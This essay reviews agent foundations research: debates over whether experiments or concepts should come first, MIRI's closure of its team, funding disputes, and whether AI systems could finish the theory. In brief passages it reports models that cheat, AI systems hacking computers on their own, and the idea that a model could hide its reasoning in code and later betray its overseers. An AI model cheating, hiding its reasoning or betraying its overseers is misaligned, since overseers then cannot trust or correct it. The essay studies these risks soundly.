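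Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, argued that having many established fields proves little, since biologists before Darwin could have said the same. Wyeth replied that biology then lacked good answers to central questions such as where species come from. He suspected that the theory of agency today is more formal and complete than biology was in 1800, but wasn't sure of the history. Benson-Tilsen responded that a biologist who had just learned Linnaeus's classification of species might also have thought the confusion was over. Even in 1900, biologists knew nothing about the networks through which genes switch each other on and off.

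By Benson-Tilsen's standard, people may always be confused about a subject without being able to tell, so calling them confused gives little guidance on what to do. Louis Pasteur treated people with a rabies vaccine in 1885 without knowing what a virus was. Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen mainly disagree about whether alignment can succeed in the same way. Wyeth thinks it may, because it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to understand every possible thing of that kind. For example, programmers can write programs they can verify, although they can't verify arbitrary programs. Benson-Tilsen thinks this won't work for minds that modify themselves, because such a mind might discard the part researchers had studied, and only a general understanding of minds would show which parts will last.

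### What experiments do in each agenda

Researchers treat data in very different ways. For each theory, the last column of the table gives a recent result that changed it or exposed a fault in it.

| Agenda | Use of data | What changed the theory or exposed a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | Researchers train networks on processes they have designed and look for the predicted beliefs | Experiment: networks tend to keep separate beliefs about separate parts, even when this loses information |
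| Singular learning theory | Researchers estimate complexity and susceptibilities in trained networks | Experiment: in a model with a billion parameters, the usual sampling method moved the weights far from where training had left them |
| Natural abstractions and condensation | Researchers run simulations and score a few small networks | Argument: tiny disagreements between agents break an early theorem on natural latents |
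| Learning-theoretic agenda | Researchers run small agents on slot machines and Newcomb's problem | Argument: the original physicalist agent could not represent the wish to prevent suffering |
| Tiling and cooperation by proof | None | Argument: Payor's FairBot is equivalent to the original |

If Simplex's first transformer had shown no trace of the fractal, the researchers would have had to give up the idea that networks store beliefs in that form. Aryal and colleagues' experiment couldn't have refuted their theory in this way, because their theorems already determine what a correct program does. If their agent had lost to an ordinary one in the worst case it was built for, they would have looked for a bug. The experiment illustrates the theory and shows that it can be implemented.

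Even in the first two agendas, no experiment has changed the core definitions, such as that of a causal state or the learning coefficient. The findings in the table affect only the account of what a transformer stores and how far to trust the estimates for large models. This is normal in science, and neither group waits for its concepts to be clear before it measures.

In the other agendas, counterexamples serve much of the purpose that experiments serve elsewhere. They have forced researchers to change definitions and abandon conjectures, which supports Altair's view that thought can provide feedback. But a counterexample can only show that a definition conflicts with itself or with what people meant by it, so a definition can pass this test and still describe nothing that a developer will ever train.

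Fernand0 rejects this middle ground in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts from June 2026. He argues that saying agent foundations needs empirical grounding is meaningless, because the field is either possible without experiments or doesn't exist. He could classify the first two agendas in the table as something other than agent foundations, but this doesn't work for natural abstractions, where Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems about a hypothesis that only experiments can confirm.

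Research that relies entirely on experiment has the opposite problem of lacking the concepts to interpret its data. MacDiarmid and colleagues have plenty of data on models that cheat, but they can't tell from it whether the models have goals of their own, because nobody has defined a goal precisely enough to look for one inside a network. This is the best current evidence that important concepts are still missing. Because it came from measurement, it also counts against the claim that thought alone will reveal what is missing, though it doesn't show that more data would supply the definition.

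### Concepts first

The claim that concepts must come first has influenced research the least of the three. Timaeus and Simplex study trained networks, so for them building has to come before theory. Developers haven't waited for the concepts to be worked out either.

People still claim that "we are confused about agency", but mainly to argue for delay. According to Wyeth, the usual argument is that AI development should wait for certain mathematical research. MIRI's leaders still held that understanding should come first when they turned from research to persuading governments. In about 2023, Altair wrote that one more person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining agent foundations, but he stayed in the field because he thought he was better suited to theory.

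Altair began at the start of 2022. He roughly expected to have something he could write up as a paper by the end of his third year, and a substantial body of results, perhaps negative ones, by the end of his sixth, in December 2027. In August 2025 he still had no theory that made strong claims. A year later, researchers mostly from his group proved their theorems on catastrophic values, which are substantial results but don't predict what any existing system will do.

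## How do participants and critics judge the change?

Altair was still within its six-year timetable in 2024, when MIRI closed its own agent foundations team because its leaders expected such research to produce results too late. Some people accept that reason and regret how slowly the work went, while others think time was never the main problem.

### Right, but too slow

After the closure, a MIRI staff member explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. This puzzled one reader, because MIRI was asking governments to halt AI development, and a halt is only useful if somebody spends the extra time on problems like these. The staff member replied that MIRI was open to research whose value depended on a halt, if it was promising and suited the institute. The leaders therefore probably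 had other doubts about agent foundations besides the lack of time, since a halt would provide more time.

Another MIRI employee later called the team a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. This is partly true. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, which Garrabrant co-wrote, shaped later experiments on trained models with unintended goals, and logical induction inspired part of Appel and Kosoy's method. But Timaeus and Simplex took their main tools from Watanabe and Crutchfield, whose work did not draw on MIRI's.

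Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, blames some of the slow progress on secrecy. His impression was that secret research goes a good deal slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He also wrote that people at MIRI assumed something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but he was never clear what. He still thought that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was holding AI safety back, and he planned to keep working on it in public. But secrecy can't explain all of the slow progress. MIRI published its agenda and logical induction before it made secrecy the default for its newer work in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* was public too.

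In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo blames the change on funding. In 2016 the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI 500,000 dollars. According to Ngo, its AI safety grants the next year included 3.75 million for MIRI, almost 10 million for university groups and 30 million for OpenAI. Ngo thinks the funder followed prestige and should have backed the people who had seen the problem first. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who called it a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment while the field was "small and weird and unproven". Ngo isn't sure which period or which funders Yudkowsky meant.

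Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected that a bigger grant in 2016 would have paid for a reckless plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI system. He cited the plan MIRI stated in about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo replied that the plan would have failed harmlessly even if MIRI still held it, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

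In 2017, the year of the larger grant, MIRI began moving most of its effort to engineering-heavy research, and it kept the agent foundations team small. More money for MIRI might not have sped up that team's work.

### Momentum or fitness

A more basic criticism is that no theory of the kind MIRI wanted exists. Ngo made this case in a September 2018 essay, which named the opposing view "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in an equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, a useful concept that has no simple equation because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings. He said realists think intelligence is like momentum, so they expect that a simple framework describes it, that an ideal decision theory exists, and that advanced AI systems are very likely to be agents. He was sceptical because the intelligence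 of people, animals and neural networks looked messy.

*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, restates the dispute as a question about what people can build on a theory. One premise of the sceptics' case is that people can hardly ever use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it. Programmers, for example, can write an application in a language that runs on an operating system that runs on a chip, because each level does almost exactly what its description says. People can't build this way on a theory of how companies behave, because the errors would add up at each level.

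Some of MIRI's results build on one another. Löb's theorem supports FairBot, and PrudentBot relies on how FairBot treats DefectBot. But these results are all mathematical, and no one has built a working AI system on top of them, which the sceptics doubted was possible.

Ngo dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, took it up about two years ago, and now calls it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at scientific progress. He admits that this may look like self-promotion. When a commenter suggested that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics, Ngo asked whether people would have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He conceded that some fields have stayed messy.

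Darwin is an awkward example for him, because his own 2018 essay used biology as an example of something that can't be reduced to a formula. Both uses are reasonable, since natural selection is a simple idea that explains a great deal but doesn't let anyone calculate the fitness of a particular beetle. MIRI wanted a theory of agency that would both explain agents and let an engineer determine whether a particular AI system is safe, but a theory could succeed as natural selection did, by explaining why agents arise and what they have in common, without doing the second.

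Open Philanthropy's objection was more practical. In 2017 its adviser Daniel Dewey gave as a main reason for limiting MIRI's funding that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would attract few newcomers. He thought MIRI was about the right size. Ngo replies that most of those researchers didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously, so their taste was a poor guide. A 2026 conference had only about 35 places, which suggests Dewey was right about recruitment, though low funding probably contributed. Soares defended the research at the time because he expected that understanding counterfactuals and similar problems would help with many known failures of AI systems at once, and perhaps with unknown ones.

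Events since then have favoured the sceptics on one point. Ngo concedes that developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Supporters of "prosaic" alignment, which works with ordinary machine learning methods, had expected this, but Ngo denies that it vindicates their research strategy. When a commenter claimed that technical safety work had become surprisingly good, he pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had hacked computers on their own.

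Mathematicians who worked on the original problems can be blunter than the sceptics. Ngo lists the FairBot result among the early insights whose depth isn't yet obvious because too few people have built on them. A commenter credited with the FairBot paper's main result replied that agent foundations has little to do with the AI systems now being developed. He called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserves funding.

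### Castles in the sky

In June 2026 a newcomer to agent foundations wrote that reading it sometimes felt like studying continental philosophy again. They compared it to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his theories in graphs and algebraic symbols. The newcomer thought Lacan's readers enjoyed decoding the symbols and felt clever for doing so, but learned little about the mind. The newcomer saw the same risk in agent foundations because its arguments often rely on metaphor, leave assumptions unstated, and build one abstraction on another.

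The main example was Critch's work on boundaries. Critch first discusses an employee who can or can't keep work out of their private life, then defines boundaries with an approximate, directed Markov blanket. The newcomer liked the idea but thought the mathematics made it look more precise than was justified. A worse problem, which the farmer and the raider illustrated, is that the definition leaves out the employee's right to be left alone, the part that made the example interesting.

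Readers objected that the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism, and that it gave few examples. One reader rightly listed Kosoy, Wentworth and the work on logical induction as counterexamples. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, for instance, states its assumptions clearly enough that anyone can see the weakest one, which is that two agents must make identical predictions. The criticism is fairer when applied to Sahil's live theory and to the idea of agents as coalitions, which have many metaphors but no theorems of their own yet. The newcomer later said that the post was not meant as a critique of agent foundations as such, and suggested that researchers tie each theory to explicit axioms.

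The most pointed criticism came in a comment from somebody who had given an introductory talk on the field at a university in Tokyo, ending with a section called "Does any of this matter?" The speaker noted that these theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and that machines that can at least simulate an agent have existed since 2022. The speaker asked why nobody had checked whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory or logical induction, whether Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian would, or whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions. The speaker knew of only vague attempts, which mostly consisted of asking the models questions.

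This criticism is a little unfair to the newer work, since Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for the geometry of beliefs and Kirchner scored a trained network's features with Eisenstat's theory of condensation. But it is accurate about decision theory, where Oesterheld and colleagues asked models for their answers and opinions without looking inside them.

Some of the tests would also be hard to interpret. Gemini might refuse an even bet on either side of a coin of uncertain bias, as an infra-Bayesian would. But many people dislike betting on unknown odds, so a model trained on human writing might do the same by imitation. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to know how the model represents its uncertainty.

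Another researcher has suggested a more modest use of current models, which is to test theories against them. Language models may not have goals in the sense that more advanced systems will, but they do achieve things, and a good theory of goals should explain how. Any theory of intelligence has to fit both kinds of system, so failing to fit language models would count against it.

### Studying what does not exist yet

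A defender of the field answered the June post by saying that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and perhaps not afterwards either. The defender compared most empirical safety work to mapping the pavement under the street lamps when people need a torch to see whether there is a hole further on. The defender accepted that theory may fail, but still preferred a small chance of solving a problem that matters.

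Another commenter replied that current models do provide some evidence. Many different kinds of system could count as superintelligent, and the kind people eventually build will probably depend on what they are building now. The commenter distrusted any claim about all possible minds. The defender agreed that such evidence was better than nothing, but pointed out that an advanced AI might invent a new kind of AI, so today's designs may not last.

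The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A theorem like Wentworth and Lorell's applies to any system that meets its conditions, no matter when it is built. Whether real systems come close to meeting those conditions is an empirical question, and researchers can only begin to answer it by studying current models.

The newcomer proposed that, if governments froze AI development, researchers could avoid the general problem by studying the next model until they were sure of it. This should be easier than a proof about all models. A reader answered that it is almost as hard, since a model could hide its reasoning in an unbreakable code and no behavioural test can rule out a later betrayal. That objection is strong against anyone who wants certainty, and it applies equally to the theorists, whose results so far don't show how to inspect a particular trained model for a planned betrayal.

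Some people in the field think its own habits are part of the problem. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between three researchers who favour a broad definition of the subject, lists a lack of interest in deep learning practice as a fault to avoid in recruits. One of the three proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior academics in fields such as information theory, so that the academics would learn which problems matter and avoid well-known mistakes. The dialogue mentions Daniel Murfet's move into singular learning theory as the kind of case they had in mind.

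### Did the field give up the hard problems?

Ngo's larger complaint is that alignment researchers abandoned the search for deep scientific understanding and settled for improving existing systems step by step. His second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that this "pragmatic alignment" helped the leading AI companies advance in the name of safety. He attributes part of the change to academic habits, since researchers who have to defend their work one paper at a time choose questions they can answer in one paper. He suspects this is one reason learning theorists spent decades on models with too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, which are easier to prove things about but reveal little about neural networks.

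This complaint fits the researchers who took over MIRI's broad goal much less well. Singular learning theory is about the models that Ngo says theorists avoided. When a commenter named it, along with computational mechanics and some theories of agents and games, as real progress in safety, Ngo said he liked them too, but that none of them had come from the pragmatic school or needed hands-on work with language models. That was true of the mathematics, but the evidence for singular learning theory now comes largely from language models with up to several billion parameters.

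A reader of the three researchers' dialogue objected to one researcher's wish for a strong signal from AI risk to guide the research. The reader thought that nobody yet knows what the basic concepts of agency are, so working backwards from a particular alignment problem would push everyone towards the same wrong ideas. The reader pointed out that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday explored without such an endpoint. Another participant compared agent foundations to climate science, where people may join to prevent harm but spend their time studying how the climate works.

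By this standard, the original programme was not pure either. One researcher argues that a vision of a general theory of agency lay behind all of MIRI's work, but that developing the theory was not MIRI's main aim for most of its history. The 2014 agenda supports this, since Soares and Fallenstein chose its problems for their importance to safety. The clearest loss is logical counterfactuals, but other hard problems, such as tiling and ontology identification, survived the change.

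It is also unclear whether more fundamental science would favour safety. Several readers asked Ngo for an insight about agents that would help align AI systems without making them more capable. One suggested that expected utility theory may have sped up reinforcement learning by helping to make "reward" a meaningful concept. Ngo answered that he had intuitions about why foundational work favours alignment but was still far from being able to explain them. Kosoy's recent algorithms show the difficulty, because a predictor with strong guarantees may be safer to rely on but is also a better predictor.

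### If AI systems finish the research

Nearly everyone who says the programme was too slow is thinking of human researchers. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that AI systems could take over work that people have no hope of finishing in time. An incomplete agenda would then serve as a prompt, so people would rely less on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since work such as interpreting language models could be useful sooner.

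Commenters on Nesov's post discussed who would give the prompt. Nikola Jurkovic thought AI companies would have to want the research done, so theorists should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted explanation of how their work helps. Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to models close to the best, so researchers who had learned how could direct the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would keep most of the computing power, and Thane Ruthenis replied that they might stop offering their best models to the public once the models became useful for cyberattacks.

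Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper is better than none but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from monitoring current systems and from policy work, and a mistaken agenda could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists found the argument attractive because it justified what they were already doing.

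How much a tenfold cut in the value of theoretical work matters depends on how likely short timelines are. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing how likely each timeline is against how much good an action would do on that timeline. To take an invented example, a year of theoretical work might be worth 10 if advanced AI is decades away and 1 if it is close, while a year of work on current systems might be worth 4 in the first case and 8 in the second.

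| Chance that advanced AI is close | Expected value of theory | Expected value of work on current systems |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 6.8 |

The two are equal at a chance of about 46%. Nesov's argument amounts to raising the 1. If AI systems were very good at finishing such work, theory could be the better choice even when advanced AI is certain to come soon.

Nesov's argument depends on whether people could trust the research that AI systems would do. One commenter on his post called the whole argument a comforting story, because nobody knows how to align those systems. Ngo lists building automated alignment researchers among the community's current mistakes because the work is so similar to making AI more capable, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his series. Nesov, however, asks what theorists should do assuming somebody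 will build them, without asking anyone to do so.

Mathematics is well suited to automation, since a computer can check a formal proof whoever wrote it. If AI systems came to prove theorems in large numbers, proofs would no longer be scarce in agent foundations, and researchers who have spent years on a few theorems might find that their definitions were more valuable than their proofs.

Checking a proof doesn't show that its definitions are right. The mathematics of Kosoy and Appel's original physicalist agent could have passed every formal check, and the agent would still have been unable to prefer a world with less suffering. People found that fault by comparing the theory with what they wanted from it.
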